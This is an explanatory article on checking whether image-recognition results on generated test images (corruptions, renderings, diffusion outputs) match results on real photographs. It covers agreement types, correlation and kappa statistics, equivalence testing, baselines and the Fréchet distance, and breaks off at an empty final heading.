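# Validating generated test images against real photographs

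## Why test on generated images, and what has to be checked?

Validating generated test images means checking whether an image-recognition system behaves the same way on computer-made or computer-altered images as it does on ordinary photographs. Developers of driving systems, face-recognition software and medical-imaging tools all test on generated images because they are cheap to make, come with correct labels and can show things that are rarely photographed. How well results on these images predict performance in real use has varied from one set of images to another.

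### Models, test sets and accuracy

A recognition model is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image as input and outputs a statement about its content. A classifier outputs one label for the whole image, such as "dog". A detector draws a box around each object and labels it, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a face-verification model predicts whether two pictures show the same person. Developers fit the model to a training set, which is a large collection of images with their correct answers. They then run the finished model on a test set of other labelled images that were not used in the fitting. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the output matches the label, so a classifier that gets 870 of 1,000 images right has an accuracy of 87 percent. Scores for detectors and segmentation models also reflect how well the boxes or regions fit, but the same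 reasoning applies.

Nobody cares about those 1,000 images for their own sake. They stand for the pictures the model will meet later. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the step from one to the other as an estimate. The tester computes the average error on n test images,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Accuracy is 1 minus this number. What the tester wants to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over every picture that could come along. The first number is a fair estimate of the second on three conditions: the test images are independent of the model, they are independent draws from the population of interest, and there are enough of them.

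Statisticians call that population a distribution, which covers the range of pictures the model could be given and how often each kind appears. A distribution shift is a change in that range or in those frequencies, as when a model trained on daytime streets is used at night.

A generated test set breaks the second condition on purpose, because a program and the person running it determine the distribution its images come from. Generating more images does not fix this. A million generated images of dogs give a very precise estimate of accuracy on generated dogs, but only further evidence can show how that estimate relates to accuracy on photographs.

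### Three families of generated image

A generated image is any test image that a computer made or changed, and the generator is the program or model that produced it. The oldest kind is the altered photograph, which the tester makes by applying a fixed operation, or corruption, to the pixels of an existing photograph. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used 38 corruptions, including noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and heavy JPEG compression. The tester decides exactly which corruption to add and how much of it. The original label still applies, since a dog under artificial fog is still a dog, and nothing else in the scene changes.

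To make a 3D rendering, the tester builds a scene from scratch out of digital objects, and a graphics engine computes what a camera would record. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, rebuilt a road intersection in Eindhoven this way, using the Unity game engine, aerial imagery and an open collection of building models. Their program scattered vehicles along the lanes, and they adjusted light and rain to match four real videos from the same spot. With rendering, the tester controls the camera, weather, lighting and position of every object. Because the program places each car, the positions are already known and nobody has to label the cars by hand. However, someone must first supply a 3D model of everything in view.

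The newest family comes from image-generating models, which are neural networks trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt ("a photo of a dog on a beach") into a picture. An editing model takes a photograph and an instruction, and changes part of the photograph. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the colour, material, size or position of objects in real photographs, as well as the weather and overall style. When they changed appearance, they kept every outline in place so the existing pixel-by-pixel labels still applied. Text can describe almost any subject, but it gives the tester only loose control, because the tester chooses the dog and the beach and the generator fills in everything else.

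An uncontrolled photograph is one for which the tester did not choose the pose, light, background or camera, such as a stranger's photograph of a dog on a beach. The dog may be half out of the frame, backlit, wet, or mostly behind a towel. Real photographs can also be controlled, as when a tester takes a dog to the beach and photographs it there. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one way to get test images of a chosen situation. It gives strong control, but it is slow, and for a polar bear it may be impossible. Searching the web returns strangers' pictures, but for uncommon combinations it often finds none with both the object and the setting.

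### Why testers generate, and what they pay

The most obvious reason to test on generated images is that they take less work to label. Fokkinga and colleagues labelled 240 real frames of their intersection by hand, while their program generated 4,000 labelled ones. Privacy is another reason. Face pictures are sensitive personal data under European law and the Illinois biometric privacy act, and Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, note that many face collections can no longer be shared once consent or privacy requirements change. Military recordings are often never shared at all. Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Photographs that have been on the web for years may also already be in a model's training data, in which case a test on them is no longer independent. *What's in Common?* (2025) gives this as an argument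 for generating new images.

The scientifically interesting reason to test on generated images is to change one thing at a time. In photographs taken by strangers, dogs on beaches differ from dogs in living rooms in distance, light, breed and wetness as well as background. If accuracy is lower on the beach photographs, we can't tell which difference caused the drop. A generator can in principle change the background and leave the dog the same.

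In practice, the generator often introduces an unintended difference, which is a change other than the condition under test. Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for plates in the grass and ran the results through a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy was 2 percent. ImageNet plates usually have food on them, but the generated plates were almost all empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. So the researchers gave the generator a new "word" for plate. They adjusted only the numbers that represent the word, leaving the network unchanged, until prompts containing it produced plates like those in ImageNet. With the new word, moving plates to the grass lowered accuracy from 90 to 75 percent, while asking for empty plates lowered it to 6 percent. Emptiness accounted for nearly all of the errors. To check this explanation,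 the researchers photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass.

Editing a real photograph can introduce unintended changes, though it should be safer than generating a whole image because most of the picture is already there. Yin and colleagues found that recolouring an object slightly disturbs its surroundings. They also measured the effect of taking a photograph apart and rebuilding it with their system, without any edit. On one of their two test sets, this lowered the average score of 13 segmentation models from 84.4 to 83.2. The score was 80.5 after a change of colour and 60.0 after a change of material. They call the rebuilding loss negligible, which is fair for material, but for colour it is nearly a third of the whole drop. They therefore compare each edit with the rebuilt picture, since comparing it with the original photograph would overstate the effect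 of colour by almost half. Newer editors still need such precautions. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, and still automatically checks that each edit changed enough inside the intended region and little outside it.

Generated test sets can also lose variety, which is harder to spot because no single picture shows it. A test set should represent the varied conditions of real use, but controlling the images removes much of that variation. A fog filter, for example, adds fog without the wet road and headlights that often accompany it. The rendered intersection in Eindhoven was simpler and less crowded than the real one, where bicycles and pedestrians filled the daytime frames. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) examined thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022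 and 2025. When the prompt contained only the object's name, many of the models produced pictures clustered in a small part of the range that real photographs cover. The individual pictures were still realistic enough for classifiers trained on photographs to classify them well.

This inflates test scores. On *GenSyn10* (2026), a generated counterpart to a well-known collection of tiny photographs, classifiers trained on the real collection scored up to 96.86 percent. Yet the generated set's recall, which measures how much of the real variety it covers, was only 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because generated textures are smooth. In *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025), a model trained on photographs also scored higher on the generated test set than on the original one.

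Generated tests are not always easier than real photographs, so testers cannot just discount the scores. *What's in Common?* found its generated scenes generally harder than its photographs, perhaps because they had odd proportions, such as a rubber duck the size of a remote control, and unusual backgrounds, such as green marble. Odd images are also difficult to obtain. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) needed images that contradict expectations, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, and had to discard many candidates. The rejections are consistent with generators drifting back to the familiar, although some were for ambiguity or poor quality. If generators do drift this way, they are unreliable for the rare cases that make generated images attractive for testing.

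### Four kinds of agreement

"The generated test agrees with reality" can mean at least four things, and a tester should decide which one to check before collecting evidence.

Score agreement means that a model's accuracy on the generated set is close to its accuracy on photographs. Anyone who wants to state an error rate needs it. Ranking agreement means that the generated set puts several models in the same order as photographs do, which is enough for choosing between them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues treat it as the minimum requirement for a generated face test, even when the scores are inaccurate. Trend agreement means that a change of condition, such as nightfall, moves accuracy in the same direction and by a similar amount on both sets. Failure agreement means that the images or situations a model fails on in the generated set also make it fail when they appear in photographs. Without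 it, a developer could spend months fixing faults that don't occur with photographs.

These can easily differ. Suppose a tester has photographs of dogs on beaches and two generated sets, X and Y, and tests two models. All the numbers are invented.

| | Photographs | Generated set X | Generated set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, day | 90% | 97% | 88% |
| Model B, day | 86% | 93% | 89% |
| Model A, night | 70% | 93% | 71% |
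| Most of model A's daytime errors | dogs half hidden | dogs half hidden | dogs far away |

Set X's scores are off by 7 points in daylight and 23 at night, but they still put A ahead of B and let the developer identify the right weakness. A buyer could rely on set X to choose a model for daytime use. It isn't reliable for deciding whether to run model A after dark, because the model's score drops 4 points at night in set X and 20 in the photographs.

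Set Y's scores are much more accurate. None is more than 3 points off, and they fall by 17 points at night, close to the true 20. But Y ranks B above A and makes distance look like the cause of errors that come from hidden dogs. The models are only 4 points apart, so scoring A 2 points too low and B 3 points too high was enough to reverse their order.

Real data can also show models ranking the same on generated images as on photographs but scoring differently. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) compared models on 50 photographs of city scenes and 50 photorealistic generated ones. The models' answers matched human judgements less often on the generated scenes, but the order of the models stayed the same. Deciding how closely the results must agree is a statistical question, and it is harder because results from two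 collections of real photographs rarely agree perfectly either.

### Testing and training are different questions

Much of the literature on generated images is about whether a model trained on them will work on photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues found far less research on testing, which examines whether a finished model's result on generated images predicts its result on photographs. Success in training does not show that generated images are suitable for testing. Crude training images can still teach a model something useful, and a later test on photographs will show whether they did. When the test images are generated, there is no such later check, so any flaw in them directly affects the reported result. Face recognition is the clearest example. Models trained entirely on generated faces now rival those trained on real ones, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues report, but the researchers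 who build them still test them on real faces.

The same generated images can work well as test images but badly as training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs easily recognised images from newer generators, but classifiers trained on those images did worse and worse on photographs.

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove that if a generator misses part of the real distribution, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on generated images and almost as bad as possible on the photographs the generator missed. Testing on generated images alone cannot expose such a classifier, however many images are used. The researchers also demonstrated one, using 32,200 images that four current generators produced as counterparts of ImageNet photographs. Its error rate was at most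 0.5 percent on the generated images and 99.25 percent on the real ones. Ordinary training did not produce anything like this. Across a varied collection of normally trained models, those that made more errors on the generated images also tended to make more on the photographs.

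## How are results on generated and real images compared?

A tester runs the same models on generated images and on photographs, then measures how much the results differ. Before running them, the tester has to decide what claim the comparison should support, which photographs to use and how much difference is acceptable.

### Setting up the comparison

Before running any tests, the tester should write down a claim specific enough to test, such as "For this family of detectors, accuracy on generated night streets is within 3 points of accuracy on photographs of night streets." This specifies the models, the condition, the kind of agreement and the largest acceptable error, while "The generated set is valid" is too vague to test. If the tester waits until the results are in to choose a claim, some number will nearly always look good, because there are four kinds of agreement and several statistics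 for each.

The real photographs should be uncontrolled and of the kind the model will process in use, and neither the model nor the generator should have been trained on them. A generator trained on the same collection may reproduce the look of its streets and cameras unusually well, so good agreement between results on generated and real images would be weak evidence about other places.

The tester also has to decide how closely the two sets should correspond. The closest option is to use twins, generated images that each match one particular photograph in content. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, made twins for Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with a label for every pixel. They kept only the labels, which map where the road, cars and people are, and used a generator to create a new image from each map. Each photograph and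 its twin therefore had the same objects in the same places and shared one set of labels. The generator had been trained on Cityscapes, so this was a favourable case.

With twins, testers can check all four kinds of agreement, including whether the model fails on both the real and generated versions of the same scene. But each twin requires a real photograph of the scene, so testers can't use twins for situations nobody has photographed.

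Generated and real sets that match only in conditions are easier to make. For example, Fokkinga and colleagues rendered an intersection with the same light and rain as the real videos, but with vehicles in different positions. A tester can compare average scores, rankings and trends between such sets, and look for situations that cause errors in both, but cannot compare images pair by pair.

Unmatched sets of generated and real images share a subject but not specific scenes. For example, SHIFT (rendered) and BDD100K (real) are both large driving datasets with varied weather, but they show different streets and traffic. If a detector scores higher on SHIFT, the reason may be the rendering or the choice of streets. A tester can still use unmatched sets to check whether a change in weather lowers accuracy on both.

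Both sets must use the same classes and labelling rules. If a pickup counts as a car in one set and as a truck in the other, a model loses points because of the labels. Half-hidden objects cause more trouble. A person labelling photographs may skip a car that is almost entirely behind a van, whereas a rendering program has the car's position and labels it anyway. Detecting such a car then counts as a false alarm in the photograph, while overlooking it counts as a miss in the rendering. Fokkinga and colleagues saw both effects in rendered twins, even after deleting every rendered label less than 15 pixels wide or high. It therefore helps to look through a sample of the errors by eye before computing anything.

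Finally, the tester runs the same models on both sets, with the same scoring rule and confidence threshold (the level of certainty above which a detector's output counts as a detection). One model is enough to support a claim about that model, but a claim about how models rank requires many models, which should resemble those that people will later compare on the generated set.

### Differences between scores

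Suppose a tester has run five models and obtained these invented accuracies.

| Model | Photographs | Generated set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 87% | −3 |
| B | 89% | 88% | −1 |
| C | 88% | 89% | +1 |
| D | 87% | 90% | +3 |
| E | 50% | 55% | +5 |

Write xᵢ for the accuracy of model i on photographs, yᵢ for its accuracy on the generated set and n for the number of models. The score difference for one model is yᵢ − xᵢ. The average over all models is

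mean difference = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ),

which is 1 point here. It shows whether the generated set is too easy or too hard overall. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which describes simulated tests for surgical robots, uses the name mean bias error for the same quantity. Positive and negative differences cancel, so the mean difference can be zero when every single score is wrong. The mean absolute error drops the signs:

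MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|.

It is 2.6 points in the table. A tester who claims that the scores agree should report both numbers, because they are in the same units as the claim.

### Correlation and ranking

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, observes that people who validate simulators and other stand-ins for real tests usually report a single correlation instead. The most common one, Pearson's r, measures how closely the models lie along a straight line on a plot of generated scores against real scores:

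r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the average scores on the two sets. It is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

Points on any rising straight line give r = 1, so a high correlation is compatible with a large constant error. Adding 8 points to every generated score leaves r unchanged because the formula subtracts the averages. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart rate monitor that always reads 10 beats per minute too high but correlates perfectly with an accurate one. Shrinking the gaps between scores by the same factor doesn't change r either. If four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent on photographs and 80, 85, 90 and 95 percent on generated images, r is exactly 1, but the mean absolute error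 is 12.5 points and every difference between models is half what it is on photographs.

For the five models in the table, r is 0.99, even though the generated set ranks the four good models in the reverse of their correct order. Without model E, r is −1. Model E is so much weaker than the others that almost any test would separate it from them, and this gap dominates the sums in the formula for r. The statisticians Bland and Altman pointed out that two methods of measuring the same thing will correlate well whenever the samples vary widely, and that the correlation does not show that their readings agree. *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* repeats this point for two ways of measuring damp timber.

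The opposite problem arises when the models are all about equally good. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out that r can then change drastically with small differences in the real scores, which are often just noise. Something similar can happen across images. Rosenzweig and colleagues correlated one model's score on each photograph with its score on the twin, class by class. For sky, the model did well on both sets but the correlation was fairly low, probably because the near-uniform scores left little variation to correlate.

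With few models, any correlation is uncertain. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, uses a standard approximation, Fisher's transformation, which converts r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

with a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of about 1/√(n − 3). From this one can compute a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values compatible with the data. For r = 0.9 it runs from 0.09 to 0.99 with 5 models, and from 0.78 to 0.96 with 24.

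The bootstrap gives an interval for r without this formula. The tester draws n models at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recomputes r. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues used this method for face recognition, the intervals for two generated sets extended below zero.

Pooling conditions gives more points to compare. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots, pools its tasks into 16 method–task pairs because each task has only four methods, too few for a stable ranking. That is a sound reason, but pooling brings back the problem of model E in another form. If night pictures are hard for every model and day pictures are easy, a generated set that reproduces only this contrast will have a high pooled correlation.

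Viola uses invented success rates for three robot programs on three tasks to show that two simulators can have the same correlation with real results, about 0.954, but differ in how well they guide choices between programs. Choosing a program for each task with one simulator lowers real success by 6.7 points compared with the best choices, while using the other lowers it by 20. Viola also proves that with K candidates, a pooled correlation alone guarantees nothing about such choices unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. A correlation of 0.9 is no guarantee once there are 15 candidates. This bound describes the worst case, and in simulations with random errors it was at least 31 times the average loss. Viola's main recommendation, which is easy to follow, is to publish both full tables of scores.

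For ranking agreement, Spearman's rank correlation is more direct. The tester sorts the models by score on each set and takes the difference dᵢ between model i's two positions. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

In the table of five models, the ranks on generated and real images differ by 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 20, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0, even though the same scores gave a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

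A ρ of 0 exaggerates the problem, though. The four good models are within 3 points of each other, so a buyer who trusts the generated set and takes D instead of A loses only 3 points. Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation to account for such margins. It takes the largest real gap between each model and any other that the generated set ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all models. In the table the gaps are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 0, which average 2 points. Viola proves that, if there is no tie for first place, picking the model with the highest generated score loses at most n/2 times this average, which is 5 points here. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and the rank violation together, which seems the safest practice.

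### Comparing image by image

To check failure agreement, a tester has to go through individual results. Suppose the tester has photographs of 250 scenes and a generated twin for each, and runs one model on all 500 images. The counts are again invented.

| | Twin right | Twin wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph right | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| Photograph wrong | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Total | 225 | 25 | 250 |

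Accuracy is 80 percent on the photographs and 90 percent on the twins. The two results are both right or both wrong for 221 of the 250 scenes, an agreement of 88.4 percent. Much of this agreement is expected by chance, because a model that is usually right on each set will often be right on both. Viola cites John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6 percent correct, although forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2 percent correct.

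Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to the right and wrong answers of two observers who had seen the same images, and the arithmetic is the same for one model and two versions of each image. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and the results are unrelated, the expected agreement is

p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

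κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Here p_exp is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so κ = (0.884 − 0.74)/0.26, or about 0.55. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The kappa of 0.55 is close to the highest value possible here. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa cannot reach 1 when the two accuracies differ. The model gets 200 photographs and 225 twins right, so in at least 25 scenes it must get one image right and the other wrong. Agreement therefore can't exceed 90 percent, and kappa can't exceed 0.62. Kappa is below 1 mostly because of the gap in accuracy, since the model rarely fails on a twin and succeeds on its photograph.

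Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95 percent interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. For the 250 twins here, the interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.7. When the researchers added intervals to part of Brain-Score, a published ranking of models by their likeness to human vision, they found that any of the top ten models could have been second best. They recommend at least 1,000 images and an accuracy of around 75 percent, because kappa is unreliable when errors are rare. If a model makes no errors on one set and some on the other, kappa is 0. For related reasons, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against comparing kappas from different studies.

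A developer may learn more from the table of counts. The model failed on 25 twins, and in 23 of those cases (92 percent) it also failed on the photograph, so the fault was real. But it failed on 50 photographs in total, and it got the twin right for 27 of them. This generated set is therefore useful for finding faults, but passing it is weak evidence that none are left. Kappa doesn't show this difference, because its value stays the same if the two sets are swapped.

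A segmentation model can get the same score on two pictures while making errors in different regions, so Rosenzweig and colleagues compared their photographs and generated twins at several levels. The correlation between scores on individual photographs and their twins was 0.40 to 0.46 over all classes, and about 0.7 for cars and for people. They then tabulated which wrong labels the model had given for each class, such as how much of the sidewalk it had labelled as road. Finally, they trained a simple rule-based program to tell from the model's output alone whether the input was a photograph or a twin. The program did this easily, and its accuracy for a class was unrelated to the gap between the model's photograph and twin scores for that class, so similar scores did not show that the model behaved similarly on both. The researchers note that a generated test may still be useful even if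 it fails such a strict check.

### Is the gap small enough?

The 10-point gap in the example comes from 250 scenes, and another 250 would have given a somewhat different gap. Researchers often run a t-test to account for this. The test divides the gap by its standard error and gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero. If p is 0.05 or more, the gap is "not significant", and many authors then write that there was no difference.

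Reading a non-significant gap as no gap is among the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026). A gap may fail to reach significance because it is tiny, or because there are too few data to detect it. Suppose the tester had used only 40 scenes, with only the twin right in 5 and only the photograph right in 1, and accuracies of 80 and 90 percent as before. The gap is still 10 points, but p is about 0.10. If a non-significant gap counted as validation, the generated set would pass only because the tester had collected fewer photographs.

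An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester fixes a margin M in advance, which is the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The test then has to reject two hypotheses: that the true gap is M or more, and that it is −M or less. With D for the observed gap and SE for its standard error, the two test statistics are

t_L = (D + M)/SE and t_U = (D − M)/SE.

In a large sample, the sets count as equivalent at the usual 5 percent level if t_L is above 1.65 and t_U is below −1.65. This is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely between −M and M.

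For twins, the standard error comes from the differences within pairs. A scene counts as +1 if only the twin was right, −1 if only the photograph was right, and 0 otherwise. For the 250 twins,

SE = √{[(27 + 2)/250 − 0.10²] / 250} ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 points. The 90 percent interval is 10 ± 1.65 × 2.1, which is about 7 to 13 points. With a margin of 3 points the generated set fails clearly, since the whole interval lies above 3. Had the tester ignored the pairing, the interval would have been about 5 to 15. Such a loss of precision can change a verdict. For one street scene, Fokkinga and colleagues found no significant difference between average scores of 0.86 and 0.88 in an unpaired test, but a clear one in a paired test.

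Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes. The invented results below illustrate them for a 3-point margin.

| Number of twins | Observed gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 points | 0 to 20 | undecided |
| 250 | 10 points | 7 to 13 | a gap exists, and equivalence fails |
| 1,100 | 0 points | −1.7 to 1.7 | equivalent, with no gap detected |
| 20,000 | 0.5 points | 0.1 to 0.9 | equivalent, although a small gap exists |

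By Lakens's formula for sample size, a tester needs roughly 1,100 twins for an 80 percent chance of passing if there is truly no gap and the results within pairs differ as often as in the example. Narrow margins therefore require many photographs, because every twin needs one.

The margin should follow from how people will use the result. By convention, drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90 percent interval for the ratio of their measured values lies between 0.80 and 1.25, as Tomek and colleagues explain. A tester of image models has to justify a margin case by case. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no practical threshold can use the smallest effect their sample is large enough to detect. That would be a poor rule for validating a test set, because having fewer photographs would widen the margin and make the test easier to pass.

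Generated and real images can give scores within the margin and still produce different rankings, as in the earlier example of dogs on beaches. Generated images that fail the margin can still be useful, because a tester can measure the gap and use it to correct the result of a larger generated test.

### The real-to-real baseline

Two collections of photographs of the same kind also give different results, because different people took them in different places with different cameras. The real-to-real baseline is the size of that difference. To measure it, the tester substitutes a second collection of photographs for the generated set and computes the same statistics for the same models. If the mean absolute error between the two real collections is 3 points, a generated set with an error of 2.6 points is about as close to the original photographs as a second real collection is. If the baseline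 is only half a point, the generated set's error is about five times the baseline.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the rule for face recognition that a generated set should not disagree with real collections more than those collections disagree with one another. One of their measures is the share of genuine pairs that a system rejects when its threshold is strict enough to accept no impostors. On this measure, each of their seven real collections had an average rank correlation of only 0.58 to 0.78 with the others, so requiring 0.9 from a generated set would have been unreasonable.

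Some of those seven real collections, however, focus on large age differences and others on extreme poses, so their results differ partly by design, which makes the baseline lenient. Three of them share many photographs, which makes their results more similar than those of independent collections would be. A better baseline comes from two collections that share no images and differ only in ways the tester considers unimportant. The tester should also compare the direction of the errors. If every model scores 3 points too high on a generated set, the mean absolute error is the same as for a photo collection on which some models score 3 points too high and others 3 points too low, but only the generated set is consistently too easy.

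The same idea works for individual images. Geirhos and colleagues compared the kappa between a network and a person with the kappa between two people, since people don't all fail on the same pictures. For twins, a similar baseline would come from taking a second photograph of each scene from a step to the side. If the model's results on the two photographs agreed with a kappa of only 0.6, then 0.55 between photograph and twin would be about as high as one could expect, although the model would still score 10 points higher on the twins than on the photographs.

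## Can one tell from the images alone that a generated set is representative?

Every comparison so far required running a recognition model on labelled photographs. Comparing the images themselves, without the recognition model, would take much less work. A tester can ask people whether the generated images look real, compute a distance between the generated set and a set of photographs, or train a network to tell the two apart. These methods don't require class labels or an advance decision about which model to test. However, a difference between two sets of images may greatly affect one model and have no effect on another.

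### Asking people

People do little better than chance at spotting the output of current generators. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Das, for the research group Epoch AI) reports that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a text-to-image service, about 71 percent of the time, and images from models released since 2025 about 54 percent of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) also found 54 percent accuracy when 165 people sorted a deliberately difficult mix of photographs and Midjourney images. They improved only a little with repeated attempts.

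How well people detect generated images depends on which images they see. In Microsoft's *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and got 62 percent right. They did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes. Kamali and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, showed 450 generated images and 149 photographs to 50,444 participants, and found that accuracy depended on scene complexity, the kind of flaw in the image, viewing time and whether a person had hand-picked the generated images. A test set of 50,000 images isn't hand-picked, so a realism score from a selection of the best ones doesn't apply to the rest.

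Medical papers often include a small version of this test. In *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment*, two clinicians each looked at 10 real and 10 generated pictures of the inner eyelid, and classified 50 and 60 percent of them correctly. The paper counts this as support for the images' anatomical realism. The support is weak because, as with a non-significant gap between two scores, a small study can easily miss a real difference. A clinician who could recognise three quarters of such images in the long run would still get 12 or fewer out of 20 right about one time in ten.

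A much larger study wouldn't answer the question either, because people and networks respond to different things. People check the hands, the shadows and the lettering on signs, but a network computes its output from every pixel, so a faint regular texture that nobody notices can change the result. People also judge one picture at a time, so they can't see that a set lacks variety. Each of the empty plates that Stable Diffusion put in the grass could have passed for a photograph, even though the set was missing the food.

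An image can be useful in a test even if people can tell it is generated. A viewer may spot artificial fog at once, but the fog may still hide the same distant cars that real fog would. People are good at finding individual faults, such as a fifth leg or a leopard labelled as a jaguar, so it is worth having them look through a sample.

### The Fréchet distance

The number that papers on image generation report most often is the Fréchet distance, or FID. To compute it, the tester runs every image through a neural network trained for some other purpose and records the activity of one of its last layers. The standard choice is Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers called features. The tester then computes the average of each feature over the photographs, and the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and shows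 how the features vary together. After doing the same for the generated images, the tester combines the results:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½].

Here μ₁ and C₁ are the averages and covariance matrix for the photographs, μ₂ and C₂ are those for the generated images, and Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term measures how far apart the centres of the two sets are, and the second how differently the images spread around those centres. With a single feature and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula becomes

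FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

This short version of the FID shows that two different faults can produce the same score. Suppose the photographs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generated set with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has an FID of 0.25, and so does a set with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The images in the first set all look slightly wrong, while the second set lacks much of the variety of the photographs.

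Some losses of variety don't affect the FID. Suppose the feature represents brightness, and half of the photographs are night scenes at −1 and half are day scenes at +1. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A generated set of mostly dusk scenes, with brightness following a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, has an FID of exactly 0.

Rare situations barely affect the FID. Suppose the values for ordinary photographs vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 percent of all photographs show something unusual that puts them around 3. A generated set that reproduces the ordinary photographs perfectly but contains none of the unusual ones has an FID of about 0.003. A set that does contain them, but has a slight tint that shifts every image by 0.1, has an FID of 0.01, more than three times as high, even though it is clearly better for most testing.

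The FID also depends on the feature network, since a difference that the network doesn't represent adds nothing to the distance. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared two generated counterparts of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. One came from Stable Diffusion and the other from a diffusion model called EDM. For each class, they measured the distance between the centre of the generated images and the centre of the photographs. With features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, two general-purpose vision networks, the EDM images were consistently closer to the photographs. For deer, the DINOv3 distances were 3.69 for Stable Diffusion and 0.52 for EDM. With features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, the Stable Diffusion deer were closer, at 1.67 compared with 2.29 for EDM.

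The researchers measured these distances between centres after reducing the features to two dimensions, which distorts distances, so an FID might not flip in the same way. But an FID starts from the same features. The researchers knew that the DINO networks gave the more useful answer in this case only because they had tested the classifiers on photographs, where those trained on the EDM images did much better.

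Small samples make the FID too high, even when both sets come from the same source. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a few hundred images can't determine them well. Two FIDs are comparable only if they use the same feature network, number of images and resizing method. No fixed value counts as good, so a tester should also compute the FID between two separate collections of photographs for comparison.

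A generated set can have a normal-looking FID and still differ from real patient images in basic ways. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) examines two sets of generated mammograms whose FIDs lie between 10 and 50, the range that earlier papers report for such images. Neither set exactly matches the patients' distribution of breast area, one of the simplest properties to measure in a mammogram.

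### Measuring realism and coverage separately

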